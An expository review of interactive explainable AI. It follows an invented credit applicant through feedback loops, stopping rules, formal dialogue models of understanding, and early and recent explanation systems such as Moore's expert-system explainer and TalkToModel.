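# Interactive explanations that adapt until the user says they understand

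## How an explanation adapts to feedback

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field that tries to make the outputs of automated systems intelligible to the people who use them or are affected by their decisions. It usually produces a fixed explanation, where everyone gets the same chart or few lines of text with no follow-up. In interactive explanation, the system offers a reason, receives the person's reaction, revises the explanation if it failed, and decides whether to stop. This cycle is called the feedback loop. Researchers built programs of this kind decades ago, and language models have made them much easier to build because they can reword almost anything on request.

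In the simplest design, the interaction ends when the user says they understand. This is a weakness because people judge their own understanding poorly and can fully understand a false explanation.

### One applicant and two revisions

*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) uses a test case in which a customer asks for a higher credit card limit. A small neural network uses six facts about the customer to score how likely approval is. The network was right 73% of the time, so even a very clear explanation of its output may explain a mistake.

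In an invented example, a bank with a similar model scores applicants from 0 to 100 and approves them at 50. One applicant scores 38. The first explanation she gets is a short table showing that credit utilisation lowered her score by 14 points, recent applications lowered it by 6, and the length of her credit history raised it by 3. She types that she doesn't understand, because she has never missed a payment.

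Her reply suggests that she may not know the word "utilisation", and she seems to think that paying on time is all that counts. The system therefore explains that utilisation is the share of her existing credit limits that she is using. She owes £4,000 against limits of £5,000, which is 80%, and the model lowers scores for high utilisation even for people who always pay. She now understands this, but asks what would have got her approved. Rewording the table can't answer that, so the second revision uses a different type of explanation. It tells her that if she had owed £2,000, with everything else the same, her score would have reached 50. She types "I understand", and the system stops.

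The table was a feature importance explanation, which gives the amount that each input contributed to one prediction. Adding her contributions to the average applicant's score of 55 gives her score of 38. A large negative contribution means that the input weighed against her, but she can't tell from it whether she would have to raise or lower that input, or by how much. Xuan and colleagues describe a reader who sees a negative contribution and wrongly concludes that the input should be raised.

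The second revision was a counterfactual explanation, which gives a small change to the inputs that would have changed the prediction. It is closer to advice than the table is, but it leaves out how much the other inputs counted. Several changes might have changed her prediction, and which one she is shown depends on the designers' choices, such as what they decide a customer can realistically alter.

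An ICE (individual conditional expectation) curve plots how one case's prediction changes as one input varies and the rest stay fixed. Suppose the applicant's score stays flat as her utilisation falls from 100% to 70%, rises steadily to 54 at 30%, and is flat again below that. Then repaying £500 would not raise her score, which neither the table nor the counterfactual shows. However, the curve does not rank utilisation against the other inputs.

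### Reaction, diagnosis, revision, stopping

Some kinds of feedback help a system adapt an explanation more than others. A low star rating shows that the user is displeased, but not why. "I don't understand" doesn't show which part of the explanation failed, but a follow-up question usually does. *I don't know anything about laptops!* (2026), a study of how people perceive digital product advisors, proposes that future systems adjust the depth of an explanation in response to explicit requests, signs of confusion in the user's behaviour or physiology, and the knowledge the user shows in conversation.

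A user who nods may not have understood an explanation, and silence is even harder to interpret. *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) describes a composite character, Margaret, who is 72 and asks her health app why it raised a concern. The app replies with a fatigue count, an average blood pressure and a medication adherence score. She reads the reply twice, puts the phone down and never raises the matter with her doctor. The reply was accurate, and Margaret gave the app no feedback that it could register as a complaint.

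The next step is diagnosis, which means estimating which quality of a good explanation was missing. Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, argues that a good explanation must satisfy the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative conversation: it should be true or probably true, informative, relevant and clear. His example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. "Because it was launched in cold weather" is true, but a listener cannot see its relevance without knowing that rubber rings sealed the booster rockets and that cold stiffens rubber. A listener who already knows about the cold learns nothing from it. "The O-rings failed" is unclear to someone who doesn't know the term. These failures need different repairs, but a user might naturally say "I don't understand" in response to at least two of them.

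Many designs therefore keep a user model, a running estimate of what the user knows, attends to or prefers. Without some diagnosis of what the user misunderstands, a system ends up repeating its explanation instead of revising it. Mathur and Desai's second character, Kimi, gets the same kind of algebra problem wrong three times, and each time her AI tutor prints the same correct solution. She misreads which term to isolate first, and the solution doesn't address that mistake.

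To revise an explanation, a system can add a missing premise, rephrase, give an example or switch to another type of explanation. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) lists other things a user might do after a first answer, most of which the credit applicant could do too. She could change the comparison ("why did you refuse me and accept my brother?"), ask for more detail about people of her age, or ask to see the past cases that most influenced the model. She could also find out how small a change would have changed the result, have the system describe her finances in different terms, or edit her own record and look at the new score.

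However, an explainer that responds to every complaint by adding material may weaken the part of the explanation that mattered. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of research from philosophy and psychology, describes experiments by Tetlock and Boettger in which people predicted a student's grades from the hours he studied each week. When the experimenters added irrelevant facts about the student, the predictions moved towards the middle, rising for a student who studied 3 hours and falling for one who studied 31.

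The stopping rule is the condition on which the system stops explaining. In the applicant's dialogue, the system stopped when she said she understood. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) prints instructions for a tutoring chatbot that follows a stricter rule. After answering a conceptual question, the chatbot must ask the learner to explain what they understood. It corrects the learner and explains more if their version is incomplete or mistaken, and otherwise gives positive feedback and stops asking. However, a learner can paraphrase well and still have missed the point. Miller cites the philosopher Michael Scriven for a stricter test, that the person should be able to answer new questions that the explanation did not cover.

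Some users may never say they understand. The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton, whose work Miller reviews, adds a rule for ending a dialogue for practical reasons, so that repeated requests for explanation cannot prolong it forever. Under idealised assumptions, one can prove that a loop of explanation and feedback ends in understanding, but those assumptions do not hold for a bank's chatbot.

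### The case for dialogue

Designers turned to dialogue because people differ in what they know and what they want to find out, and because people already explain things to each other through conversation. Hilton divides explanation into two stages. The explainer first works out what caused the event, then fits that finding to a particular listener's question, which Hilton calls explanation-tuning. Someone who asks about the design of the Challenger shuttle should hear about the faulty seals, while someone who asks about the decision to launch that day should hear about the cold, even though both answers come from the same account of the accident. A fixed explanation can identify the causes correctly, but its designer has to guess what the listener will want to know.

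Miller brought this argument to AI researchers, who in his view had mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, and they expect one or two causes, not the complete set. The person explaining also chooses causes to suit the listener. In an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues, participants explained why a boy called George had committed an assault after a school fight. Some believed their listener already knew about George, and others believed the listener knew about the fight. Both groups picked causes they thought the listener had not yet heard. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) takes a similar position from a machine learning perspective, and suggests that repeated rounds of explanation may be necessary to clear up confusion.

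Weld and Bansal start from a different problem, which is how a user can trust that a simplified explanation has not left out something important. Modern models are too complicated to follow, so any explanation of one has to simplify it. They propose making the explainer interactive, so that users can "drill down until they are satisfied with their understanding". They add that a house buyer whose mortgage application failed has different concerns from a developer debugging the same model, and that even an explainer with an accurate model of its user will face follow-up questions. They illustrate the proposal with a possible dialogue about an image classifier that tells dogs from fish.

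All this makes dialogue plausible but does not show that it works. Slugoski's participants adapted their explanations to their listeners, but that is not evidence that the listeners understood more as a result. Weld and Bansal's phrase also implies that the explanation should stop when the user is satisfied, which assumes that a user who wants no more detail has had enough of the right kind.

### Feedback that corrects the model

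The applicant might have replied instead that she repaid £2,000 last week and that the bank's record is out of date. That objection is about the data, and a clearer explanation would not resolve it. A credit analyst reading the same table might object that recent applications should not count at all, which is an objection to the model. Weld and Bansal list both kinds of objection alongside requests for more detail, so it is easy to miss the difference between an objection and a request. They also cite a case in which a readable model of pneumonia risk had learned that asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying, probably because patients with asthma received prompt and aggressive treatment. A doctor who understands that explanation does not need another version of it and will want to set the asthma term to zero.

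Explanatory interactive learning is designed around such corrections. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso and Kersting, 2019) proposes a method in which the program picks an example, predicts its label, and shows the user which words or parts of an image the prediction rested on. If the label is wrong, the user supplies the right one. If the label is right but the reasons are wrong, the user marks the parts that should not have mattered. The program then makes copies of the example, changing those parts but keeping the label, adds the copies to the training data, and refits the model. On a benchmark of clothing images, a network trained without these corrections scored 98% on its training images but 48% on the test images. With the corrections, it scored between 82% and 86% on the test images.

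This loop stops when the budget runs out or the model is good enough, whether or not the user understands. The method also assumes that the user's objection is correct. An applicant's "I don't follow" is no evidence about whether the model scored her properly, and a bank that refitted its model after every such message would soon have a bad model.

### Four things that "good" can mean

By the end of her dialogue, the applicant would probably call the explanation good, which could mean at least four things. Satisfaction is the user's own report that an explanation is clear, sufficient or helpful. Tested understanding is what the user can do or answer correctly afterwards, measured without asking for her opinion of the explanation. One common measure is the simulation test, in which the user predicts the model's output for a given case. Faithfulness is a property of the explanation, which is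 faithful if it correctly describes what the system did and why. The fourth is the user's subsequent decision, which can turn out badly even when she is satisfied, her tested understanding is good and the explanation is faithful.

In the dialogue as it stands, a user can be satisfied with an explanation and still fail a test of understanding. If asked for her score at 70% utilisation, the applicant would answer 41, because she knows two points, 38 at 80% and 50 at 40%, and draws a straight line between them. The model's answer is 38, because her curve is flat there. Everything she heard was true and she was content with it, but it left a gap that she filled with a reasonable guess. Conversely, a customer who finds it outrageous to penalise people who always pay might give the same explanation one star and then predict every score correctly.

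Suppose the chatbot had blamed her short credit history. That reason is simple and believable but false, since her history added 3 points. She could be just as satisfied with it and repeat it accurately. Even a simulation test might miss the error. If customers with short histories also tend to carry high balances, the wrong reason will predict roughly the right scores for most of them. Mathur and Desai's third character, David, faces the same problem. His travel assistant attributes its recommendation to his earlier remarks about his child and the outdoors. He is happy with that explanation, but he can't tell whether those remarks shaped the choice or the assistant constructed the reason afterwards.

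A complete printout of the network's weights would be perfectly faithful but useless to the user. Weld and Bansal hold that ease of understanding and faithfulness almost always conflict, because any simplification of a large network loses some accuracy about what it did. If so, a system that simplifies its explanation each time the user complains keeps giving up faithfulness for ease of understanding.

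People's ratings of an explanation don't track its truth very closely. Hilton reports an experiment about a watch that breaks when a hammer strikes it. When participants learned that the blow was part of a routine factory test, they rated "the hammer hit it" as a less informative, less relevant and worse explanation, but still believed it as firmly as before. Weld and Bansal cite work by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in which people preferred an explanation with one cause to one with two, even when the two-cause explanation was more probable.

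Mathur and Desai point to research in which explanations that scored well on faithfulness often failed to help people decide. The same could happen to the applicant. She knows exactly how the model treats utilisation, so she opens a second card with a £5,000 limit. Her £4,000 debt is now 40% of her total limits, which should bring her to 50, but the new card also counts as another recent application and leaves her just below the mark.

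The bank officer who handles her case also has to make a decision, and risks overreliance, which means following a system's advice when it is wrong. Weld and Bansal cite Koehler's finding that people think a claim is more likely to be true simply because they are given an explanation for it. If the bank's model does no better than the one Xuan and colleagues trained, more than a quarter of its outputs are wrong, and the chatbot can explain the wrong outputs as fluently as the correct ones.

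## Formal models of when the dialogue ends in understanding

To prove that a feedback loop ends in understanding, one must first define understanding. *A new dialectical theory of explanation* (Walton, 2004) defines a successful explanation as a transfer of understanding from one party in a dialogue to the other. An explanation differs from an argument because both parties already accept the thing to be explained. In the credit dialogue, both accept that the applicant scored 38, and she wants to know why. The explainer must supply a chain of reasoning that leads to the accepted fact, and the listener must understand every premise and inference in it. The explainer also needs some grasp of how the listener sees the matter. In Walton's example, Arlene can explain the office photocopier to Bob because she knows which of its features someone used to ordinary copiers wouldn't expect.

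Walton warns that feeling confident that one has understood something can be highly misleading. He therefore ties understanding to commitments, the statements a person has openly accepted during the dialogue. Both parties can see these, whereas beliefs are often private. But commitments can be false, so an applicant who accepts a false reason for her score and follows every step from it still meets Walton's conditions for the listener.

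Walton (2011), in *A dialogue system specification for explanation*, divides the dialogue into an opening stage, an explanation stage and a closing stage. To test whether understanding has passed from one party to the other, the parties shift to an examination dialogue. Walton (2006), in *Examination dialogue*, describes this as one party questioning the other, sometimes antagonistically, to find out what the other knows, as lawyers do in cross-examination. Bodlović, Lewiński and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Dialogues and Digital Medicine*, simplify Walton's model and use a weaker criterion, requiring only that the explainer has answered every question and challenge and that the user has no further demands.

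The credit applicant meets the weaker criterion as soon as she types "I understand". If the chatbot examined her, it would discover her wrong answer about 70% utilisation and have to resume the explanation. Walton's 2004 paper leaves open how successful an explanation has to be, so a designer who adopts the test must still decide how many questions to ask and how many wrong answers to allow.

### Explanations as trees

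Luo, Studer and Dastani (2023), in *Providing personalized Explanations*, give a mathematical definition close to Walton's conditions on premises and inferences. They use justification logic, in which a formula can express both an agent's belief in a statement and her reason for it. An explanation is a tree of statements. The root is the claim to be explained, the leaves are premises that the explainer simply asserts, and every statement except the leaves follows from those directly above it. The simplest two-step explanation is a chain from A to B to C.

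The applicant's case fits this pattern with a little invention:

- A: she owes £4,000 against credit limits of £5,000.
- B: the model took points off her score for her borrowing.
- C: her score came out below 50.

She can justify A from her statements. She can also justify the step from B to C, because her table shows a deduction of 14 points and a final score of 38, and restoring the 14 points would raise it to 52. She can't justify the step from A to B. She has never missed a payment and sees no reason why owing money should lower her score.

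Luo and colleagues represent a person's reason for a statement as a term, built up from her reasons for the premises and for the steps. Where she has no reason, the term contains a placeholder. After hearing the first explanation, the applicant's reason for C is

d(B→C) · x

where d(B→C) stands for her grounds for the second step and x marks the missing derivation of B from A. She understands an explanation if and only if her term for its claim contains no placeholders. Luo and colleagues state an equivalent condition, which is that she can justify every premise and every step.

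The logic requires the applicant's term for C to come from the premises and steps of the explanation itself. She already knows that she scored below 50 because the bank told her, but knowing this doesn't help her understand how the score came about.

The logic also allows people to miss conclusions that follow from what they already believe. In standard justification logic, someone with a reason for "if F then G" and a reason for F automatically has a reason for G. Luo and colleagues drop that rule, since a person who drew every available conclusion would never need an explanation. Dropping it makes repair possible. Let D be the further statement that the applicant is using 80% of her limits. She can get from A to D by arithmetic. Suppose she has also read in a leaflet from the bank, and believed, that the model takes points off people who use most of their limits, even if they always pay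 on time. That gets her from D to B. She has been able to take each step for some time but has never combined them to get from A to B.

When the chatbot explains B by way of D, she can construct a complete reason for B, and it replaces the placeholder in her reason for C:

d(B→C) · (d(D→B) · (d(A→D) · t(A)))

Here t(A) is her reason for A. She now understands why her score was below 50, although the chatbot never repeated the second half of its first explanation.

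### Choosing what to say next

The chatbot can't see these terms and has to infer them from feedback. In the model, the user returns a tree of the same shape as the explanation, with a one or a zero for each statement. A one for a premise means she can justify it. A one for a derived statement means she understands the whole part of the explanation that leads to it. If one statement gets a zero, so does every statement derived from it, including the claim.

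The applicant's feedback on the first explanation is 1/0/0. The chatbot can infer that she can justify A but not the step from A to B. It can infer nothing about the step from B to C, because C would get a zero whether or not she could follow that step. Formally, the explainer starts with a set of possible worlds, each a complete description of how things might be, including what the user can justify. After each round, it deletes the worlds that conflict with the user's feedback.

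It then considers only explanations that it can fully justify and that contain no part it believes the user cannot justify. These include explanations of the earliest points of failure (here, B) and new explanations of the original claim. From these, it picks the one with the fewest premises and steps, counted together, that it is unsure the user can justify. It breaks ties by choosing the explanation with the fewest steps.

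Suppose the chatbot is sure that the applicant can do the arithmetic from A to D and unsure only about the step from D to B. The repair then has one uncertain part. A fresh explanation might start from two premises, the average applicant's score and the model's three adjustments to it, and add these up to get 38. If the chatbot has yet to learn whether she accepts each premise, the fresh explanation has two uncertain parts, so the chatbot chooses the repair. If it has already learned that she accepts both, and knows she can add, the fresh explanation has no uncertain parts, so the chatbot uses it instead.

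In Luo and colleagues' example, a sick user asks why he should drink more water. The chatbot replies that sickness causes fluid loss, which water replaces, but he can't follow the first step. Because explaining that step would be complicated, the chatbot instead argues that sickness makes you thirsty, so you should drink. He can justify every part of this argument, and the conversation ends.

Luo, Studer and Dastani prove in *Tailoring Explanations Through Conversation*, an extended version of the paper, that the rule favours omitting support for any statement the explainer knows the user can already justify. They conclude that more explanation is not always better.

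Luo and colleagues don't discuss how the rule treats relevance, but the credit example exposes a weakness. The sum that leads to 38 is correct and easy to follow, yet it doesn't explain why the model penalises someone who always pays, which is what the applicant wanted to know. The rule counts uncertain parts and steps, so it doesn't favour an explanation that addresses the point that confused her, and it includes no equivalent of Hilton's maxim of relevance.

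### What the proposition guarantees

The main result is Proposition 5.3. Suppose the user understands some explanation E of a claim F, and the explainer is aware of E, which means that the explainer can justify all of it. Then there is a finite conversation that begins with the user's question about F and alternates between explanations and feedback, in which the explainer chooses every explanation by the rule above. At the end, the user has a complete reason for F, constructed from E, and her feedback on the last explanation consists entirely of ones.

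To prove this, Luo and colleagues combine all the explanations of F that the explainer knows into one tree. After each round of feedback, the explainer can prune parts that the user cannot justify. If the feedback is truthful, the explainer never prunes a part that she can justify, so E survives. The tree contains finitely many explanations, and the rule lets the explainer return to the original claim in every round, so it eventually finds E. If the final feedback still contained a zero, the user could not have constructed a complete reason for F, which contradicts the previous step.

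The proposition is that a successful conversation exists, not that every conversation following the rule succeeds, although the paper's abstract reads as if it makes the stronger claim ("the conversation terminates"). The difference could matter when several explanations tie for first place and the explainer has to pick one. The proof does suggest the stronger result, since truthful feedback rules out each explanation that fails and there are finitely many explanations. But neither version of the paper states that result or limits the number of rounds, so a conversation could still take more rounds than a customer will tolerate.

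The two conditions at the end of the proposition also need to hold together. After the chatbot's repair, the applicant's feedback on A, D and B is 1/1/1. She has a complete reason for C only because she could already justify the step from B to C, but the chatbot never learned that she could. If she couldn't, her feedback on the repair would have been the same, and a chatbot that stopped at the first row of ones would have left her original question unanswered. The paper doesn't mention this problem, but it follows from the definitions. A designer could avoid it by having the chatbot ask about C again before stopping.

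### A one that should have been a zero

Luo and colleagues assume that feedback is truthful, which is a stronger condition than sincerity. Under their definition, a user marks a premise 1 exactly when she can justify it, so an honest mistake violates the assumption just as a lie does. Such mistakes are common. The 2023 proof justifies the assumption by a property of the logic that makes every belief true, but that property doesn't determine what a user reports. The extended version drops this justification and simply assumes truthfulness.

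Suppose the applicant thinks the first explanation sounds reasonable and gives all three statements a one. The chatbot deletes every possible world in which she can't justify the step from A to B. The actual world is among those deleted, so in every world that remains, she can justify a step that she can't actually justify. Luo and colleagues mention this danger when they introduce the assumption. Because she gave no zeros, the chatbot has nothing to repair and stops. It has received the same feedback as it would after a success, but her reason for C is still d(B→C) · x.

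Their rules also imply that the error will affect later conversations if the chatbot keeps its beliefs about her. Suppose she returns a week later and asks again why her score was below 50. The chatbot is now certain that she can justify the step from A to B, so it prefers the short chain that failed to the longer one through D, which would explain the step she missed.

A mistaken zero, by contrast, can rule out an explanation she could have followed. If she hastily gives B a zero after the repair, and ones to A and D, the chatbot treats the step from D to B as one she can't justify and never uses it again. If the explanation through D was the only one she could follow, the chatbot ends up with no explanations left to offer, even though a suitable one existed at the start.

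### The other assumptions

In this logic, anything a user can fully justify is true. The 2023 paper calls the relevant attitude "belief", but its rules allow no false beliefs, and the extended version renames it "knowledge". If the applicant believed a chatbot that falsely blamed her short credit history, the logic couldn't describe her as having understood that reason, because nobody in the model can have a complete reason for a falsehood. The explainer is also limited to statements it can justify, so it can't offer the false reason. The theorem therefore assumes faithfulness. Walton's commitments, by contrast, allow for a listener who has understood something false.

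True statements and valid steps don't guarantee a faithful explanation either. Suppose the bank sends a blue letter to every applicant who scores below 50 and to nobody else. From "you received a blue letter" she can infer that her score was below 50, and she can justify both the premise and the step. By the definition, she understands this explanation of her score, although the letter didn't affect the score. The extended version compares its definition with the philosopher Carl Hempel's account, in which explanation is a purely logical relation between premises and conclusion. Walton accepts that account for some scientific explanations, but thinks it must be supplemented by considering what the particular listener is asking.

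The proof also requires the number of explanations to be finite, which Luo and colleagues ensure by giving each agent finitely many reasons. That suits a program with a fixed set of facts and rules. A chatbot built on a language model has no such list, and most of what it produces after a complaint would be new wording for the same statements. In the logic, new wording for the same tree is not a new explanation, so the theorem does not cover rephrasing, which is what such chatbots do most easily.

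The most demanding assumption is that the explainer already has an explanation the user can follow. The user must be able to justify every premise and step of it before the conversation begins, so the theorem is about searching a collection that is known to contain a suitable explanation. This is why the applicant needed the leaflet. In her original dialogue, she believed the chatbot when it told her that the model lowers scores for high utilisation, but the logic has no rule that lets a user accept a premise on the explainer's word. The extended version notes that a user could also learn new steps of reasoning from an explanation, and leaves this to future work.

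Most of the explanation a bank's customers receive consists of facts about the model that they cannot independently check. A designer could extend the logic to let customers accept those facts on trust, but would then need some other guarantee that the chatbot's statements were true.

### When the user objects

A user may understand an explanation and still reject it. Luo and colleagues give the example of a driver who tells a policeman that he was speeding because he was on his way to a party. They leave acceptance, and disagreement about the steps, to future work. Arioua and Croitoru had already modelled some disagreements in *Formalizing Explanatory Dialogues* (2015), where they extended Walton's system to let a dialogue switch from explaining to arguing.

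In their system, the explainer asserts a fact, the user asks for an explanation, and the explainer either attempts one or admits that it can't. The user can reply that she understands, that she doesn't understand a particular statement, or that the explanation as a whole makes no sense to her. Either party can return to an earlier point. The system keeps a list of the statements that the user has asked about but hasn't yet said she understands, and the dialogue counts as successful if the list is empty at the end. To prevent circular explanations, the explainer can't use anything still on the list.

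If the user doubts a statement in the explanation, she and the chatbot can argue about it. The applicant who repaid £2,000 last week might challenge the claim that she is using 80% of her limits. The chatbot would then have to produce evidence for it. If the chatbot wins, the system removes the statement from the list of things she hasn't understood. That seems premature, since proving that she was using 80% of her limits doesn't show her why it matters.

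Arioua and Croitoru also prove that their dialogues end if every statement has finitely many explanations and each explanation is finite. If every statement has k explanations of k statements each, and the longest chain of explanations has length D, the number of moves is at most on the order of k to the power D. For k = 3 and D = 5, this bound is 243, up to a constant factor. The theorem does not guarantee understanding, because the dialogue also ends in the worst case, where the user asks about every statement, gets an explanation each time and understands none of them.

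Their success criterion depends on self-report as heavily as Luo and colleagues' does. They concede that an empty list can't establish that the user has understood, and suggest Walton's examination dialogue as an alternative. They also forbid users to take back a declaration of understanding, so an applicant who discovered her mistake about the 70% figure could not tell this system that she had been wrong to say she understood. They recognise that someone can wrongly believe they understand and deserve a second chance, but set the problem aside for simplicity.

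Some users need more from the dialogue than understanding. Bodlović and colleagues argue that a doctor who questions a diagnostic system typically wants to know whether the diagnosis is justified or true. In their example, a 32-year-old woman has dark urine, a high fever and a dry cough, and the system diagnoses autoimmune haemolytic anaemia associated with a respiratory infection. The doctor asks why it isn't acute leukaemia, which could also cause those symptoms. The system answers that leukaemia wouldn't explain two of the laboratory findings.

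Bodlović and colleagues take understanding to include the ability to reason correctly about similar cases, and they doubt that a doctor needs this ability to treat a particular patient. If the patient is a woman who was never addicted to drugs, her doctor gains nothing from knowing whether a past addiction would change the diagnosis. They grant that other hypothetical questions can matter, because a doctor who would misdiagnose a 32-year-old man with the same symptoms may also be misjudging the evidence about the woman. A system that ended the dialogue as soon as the doctor understood how anaemia explains the symptoms would end it before the doctor had asked about leukaemia.

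## Systems that answer a follow-up or a complaint with a new explanation

In Luo and colleagues' model, the user marks every statement in an explanation with a one or a zero. Real users give less precise feedback. The computer scientist Johanna Moore recorded a student and a teacher discussing a programming exercise. When the student said only "Oh... uh... uh...", the teacher described another way to solve the problem. Moore and Paris (1992), in *Exploiting user feedback to compensate for the unreliability of user models*, conclude from conversations like this that listeners often can't pinpoint what they have missed, and that experts manage with only a rough initial idea of what a listener knows because the listener keeps asking questions. Most programs of the time that tailored text to a reader tried to get it right in one attempt, so they needed a detailed and correct user model, which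 nobody had a practical way to supply.

### Tracing a "Huh?" to its cause

Moore and William Swartout built their explainer for expert systems, which are programs that apply hand-coded specialist knowledge. Its central idea, described in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation* (Moore and Swartout, 1989), is that the explainer keeps a record of how it planned its own text. The record contains the goal of each part, the strategy the explainer chose, the other strategies it could have used, and anything it assumed about the user.

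They tried the idea on a system that recommends stylistic improvements to Lisp programs. The user types questions in a restricted form of English, such as "Why?", or just types "Huh?". In *Pointing*, Moore and Swartout (1990) added a second way to ask, in which the user highlights part of the explanation and picks from a menu of questions about it. They added it because programs have trouble working out which part of an earlier text a typed question refers to.

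To plan an answer, the program searches a library of strategies for one that serves its current goal, such as persuading the user to make a change. A strategy's conditions about Lisp or the advice itself must hold, but the program can assume that conditions about the user hold, because its user model may be incomplete. For example, if nothing in the model shows that the user knows a term, the program can use the term anyway and record the assumption that the user knows it.

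Readers need to know a little Lisp to follow the sample dialogue in Moore and Paris. SETQ stores a value under a variable's name. SETF can do that or store the value elsewhere, such as in one half of a pair. CAR and CDR fetch the two halves of a pair.

A user asks an advisory program to help make his code easier to read and maintain. The program has already scanned the code, found SETQ, CAR and CDR in it, and recorded that he knows them. When it recommends replacing a SETQ instruction with SETF, he asks why. The program finds six goals that the change serves, ranging from applying this particular replacement to improving the code in general. It picks maintainability, the most specific goal he is known to share, and answers that SETF is more general because it can assign a value to any "generalized variable", whereas SETQ works only on simple variables.

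The user model doesn't list "generalized variable" as a term the user knows. In verbose mode the adviser would have defined the term immediately, but it is in terse mode, so it uses the term and records the assumption that the user knows it. When the user types "Huh?", the adviser searches its record, finds that assumption, and adopts the new goal of explaining what a generalized variable is.

The adviser could name the broader class that generalized variables belong to, generalise from something the user knows, or give examples. The second strategy would connect with four concepts he already knows and the others with two, so the adviser chooses the second. It explains that simple variables are storage locations named by symbols, and that a generalized variable is a storage location that any access function can name. He types "Huh?" again. This time the adviser's record contains no assumption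 that could explain the failure, so it treats the whole explanation of the term as a failure and turns to the strategies it hasn't tried. It follows a rule that favours examples after a failed definition, and offers the two halves of a pair, which CAR and CDR name. It can use these because both functions appear in his code. The published dialogue ends before he replies.

The program makes these choices by adding up weighted scores:

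score of a strategy = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₅h₅

The five h terms measure how many assumptions the strategy needs, how many familiar concepts it uses, how many concepts it shares with the earlier dialogue, how specific it is and how much text it produces. The program scales each term against the other candidates to lie between 0 and 1. For example, if the weights are −0.9 for assumptions and 0.5 for familiar concepts, and the other terms are ignored, a strategy that uses one familiar concept and needs no assumptions scores 0.5. A strategy that also needs one assumption scores 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, so the program prefers the first. The designers set the weights by hand and keep them fixed throughout a dialogue.

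The first repair worked only because the program had recorded its assumption that the user knew the term "generalized variable". If the user model had wrongly listed the term as familiar, there would have been no assumption to find. The program would have tried to replan the entire explanation and, if it had no other strategy, would have shown a menu of follow-up questions, including "What is a generalized variable?", leaving the user to locate the fault.

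The system can't address a user's misconceptions, because its user model treats what the user knows as a subset of what the program knows. Such a model could record that the credit applicant doesn't know the word "utilisation", but not that she wrongly believes paying on time is all that counts. Moore and Paris leave misconceptions aside and point to research on tutoring programs that deals with them.

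The adviser stops explaining when the user types "OK" or has no more questions. Moore and Paris also suggest that if the user asks nothing after a definition, the program could record that he now knows the concept, though they want empirical studies of what a system should conclude from such behaviour. Margaret read her health app's figures twice and put down her phone without asking anything, so a program following this rule would record that she understood them, whether or not she did.

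Moore and Paris support the design with this worked example and report no test with users. Cawsey (1995), reviewing Moore's book *Participating in Explanatory Dialogues*, found the same gap in it. She doubted that more adaptive explanations would necessarily be more effective, and called for studies comparing adaptive systems with non-adaptive ones. She added that most people in the field, herself included, shared the weakness.

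### Checking before the end

Alison Cawsey's program EDGE explains how simple electronic circuits work. These explanations are long, and a student who gets lost early gains little from the rest. EDGE therefore pauses after each sentence so the student can choose a response from a menu.

*Generating Interactive Explanations* (Cawsey, 1991) describes EDGE, a program that plans what to explain separately from the conversation around it. This lets it handle an interruption and then resume. If a student asks about something EDGE plans to cover later, it can say it will get to that in a moment. If the student insists, it answers straight away and then goes back to its plan.

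EDGE builds its initial model of the student from the level of expertise the student claims and what people at that level typically know. According to Carberry's (1994) review of Cawsey's book *Explanation and Interaction*, a student's reply can then change the model's entry for one concept, or shift the student's presumed level of expertise, which changes the entries for many concepts together. When an explanation fails, EDGE can withdraw an assumption about what the student knew or switch to a different rule for explaining the same content. It also asks students whether they know a concept before deciding how to explain something that depends on it.

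That question reveals gaps a student would not have mentioned, but the answer is still a self-report. Asking the credit applicant to calculate her utilisation would be a better check than asking whether she knew the word.

Moore and Paris doubted that this kind of checking suits expert systems. A tutor has a curriculum to cover, but someone using an expert system wants a recommendation, so they thought it inappropriate for the program to test her understanding or elaborate without being asked. Their objection has some merit, since a bank customer has not asked to be taught, but a program that waits for questions depends on the customer to notice that she has misunderstood.

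EDGE ends an explanation when it has covered the material in its plan and dealt with any interruptions. To evaluate it, Cawsey recorded sessions in which people used it to get explanations of four circuits, and gave the users a questionnaire about its performance and acceptability. Carberry notes that the main aim was to find improvements, not to establish whether the approach worked. She also lists limitations the users faced, including the menus, the simple sentence templates and their lack of much control over the direction of the explanation.

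### Choosing a different counterfactual

People wrote the knowledge in these early programs and could store the reasons for it at the same time. A model trained on data contains no such reasons, so an explainer has to work them out by probing the model. Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach's Glass-Box, demonstrated in 2018, does this through a voice assistant. The user plays a loan applicant and asks aloud about the decision. Glass-Box answers with a counterfactual explanation, and the user can follow up with "what if" questions or adjust the conditions that the counterfactual may use.

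The second option helps when a counterfactual is true but useless to the person who receives it. The credit applicant's first counterfactual had her owing £2,000 instead of £4,000. If she can't repay £2,000, she could ask for one that keeps her debt at £4,000. The system might then find that the model would have approved her with a longer credit history and fewer recent applications.

Glass-Box does not need to diagnose the problem, because the user names the condition she wants to change or keep fixed. This makes an explanation easy to repair if she can say what is wrong, but the system has little information to work with if she can only say "Huh?". The conversation lasts as long as she has questions. Sokol and Flach drew their lessons from building the device and presenting it to audiences, which can show that people can hold such a conversation but not that they understand the model better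 afterwards.

### Turning questions into operations

TalkToModel, which Dylan Slack and colleagues published in 2023, accepts much freer questions about models that work on tables of data. A language model translates each question into a short command in a language similar to SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A separate program runs the command on the model being explained and inserts the result into an answer. If the applicant asked which facts mattered most, the language model would write a command for feature importance, and the figures would come from the bank's model.

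In the user study, 73% of 45 healthcare workers agreed that they would choose TalkToModel over a point-and-click dashboard for explaining a disease-prediction model, and 85% of 13 machine learning professionals agreed that it was easier to use. These figures measure preference. Participants also answered questions about the model with each interface, and got more right with TalkToModel. But they could use the tool while answering, so a correct answer shows that they could look something up. A simulation test would measure what they could predict about the model on their own.

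*INTERROLANG* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues) extends the design to models that classify text. Users can ask about a model that flags offensive tweets, one that answers yes-or-no questions from a Wikipedia passage, and one that labels lines of dialogue as, for example, questions or requests. They can ask which words mattered to a prediction, which training examples resemble the input, what edit would change the label, or where the model tends to make mistakes.

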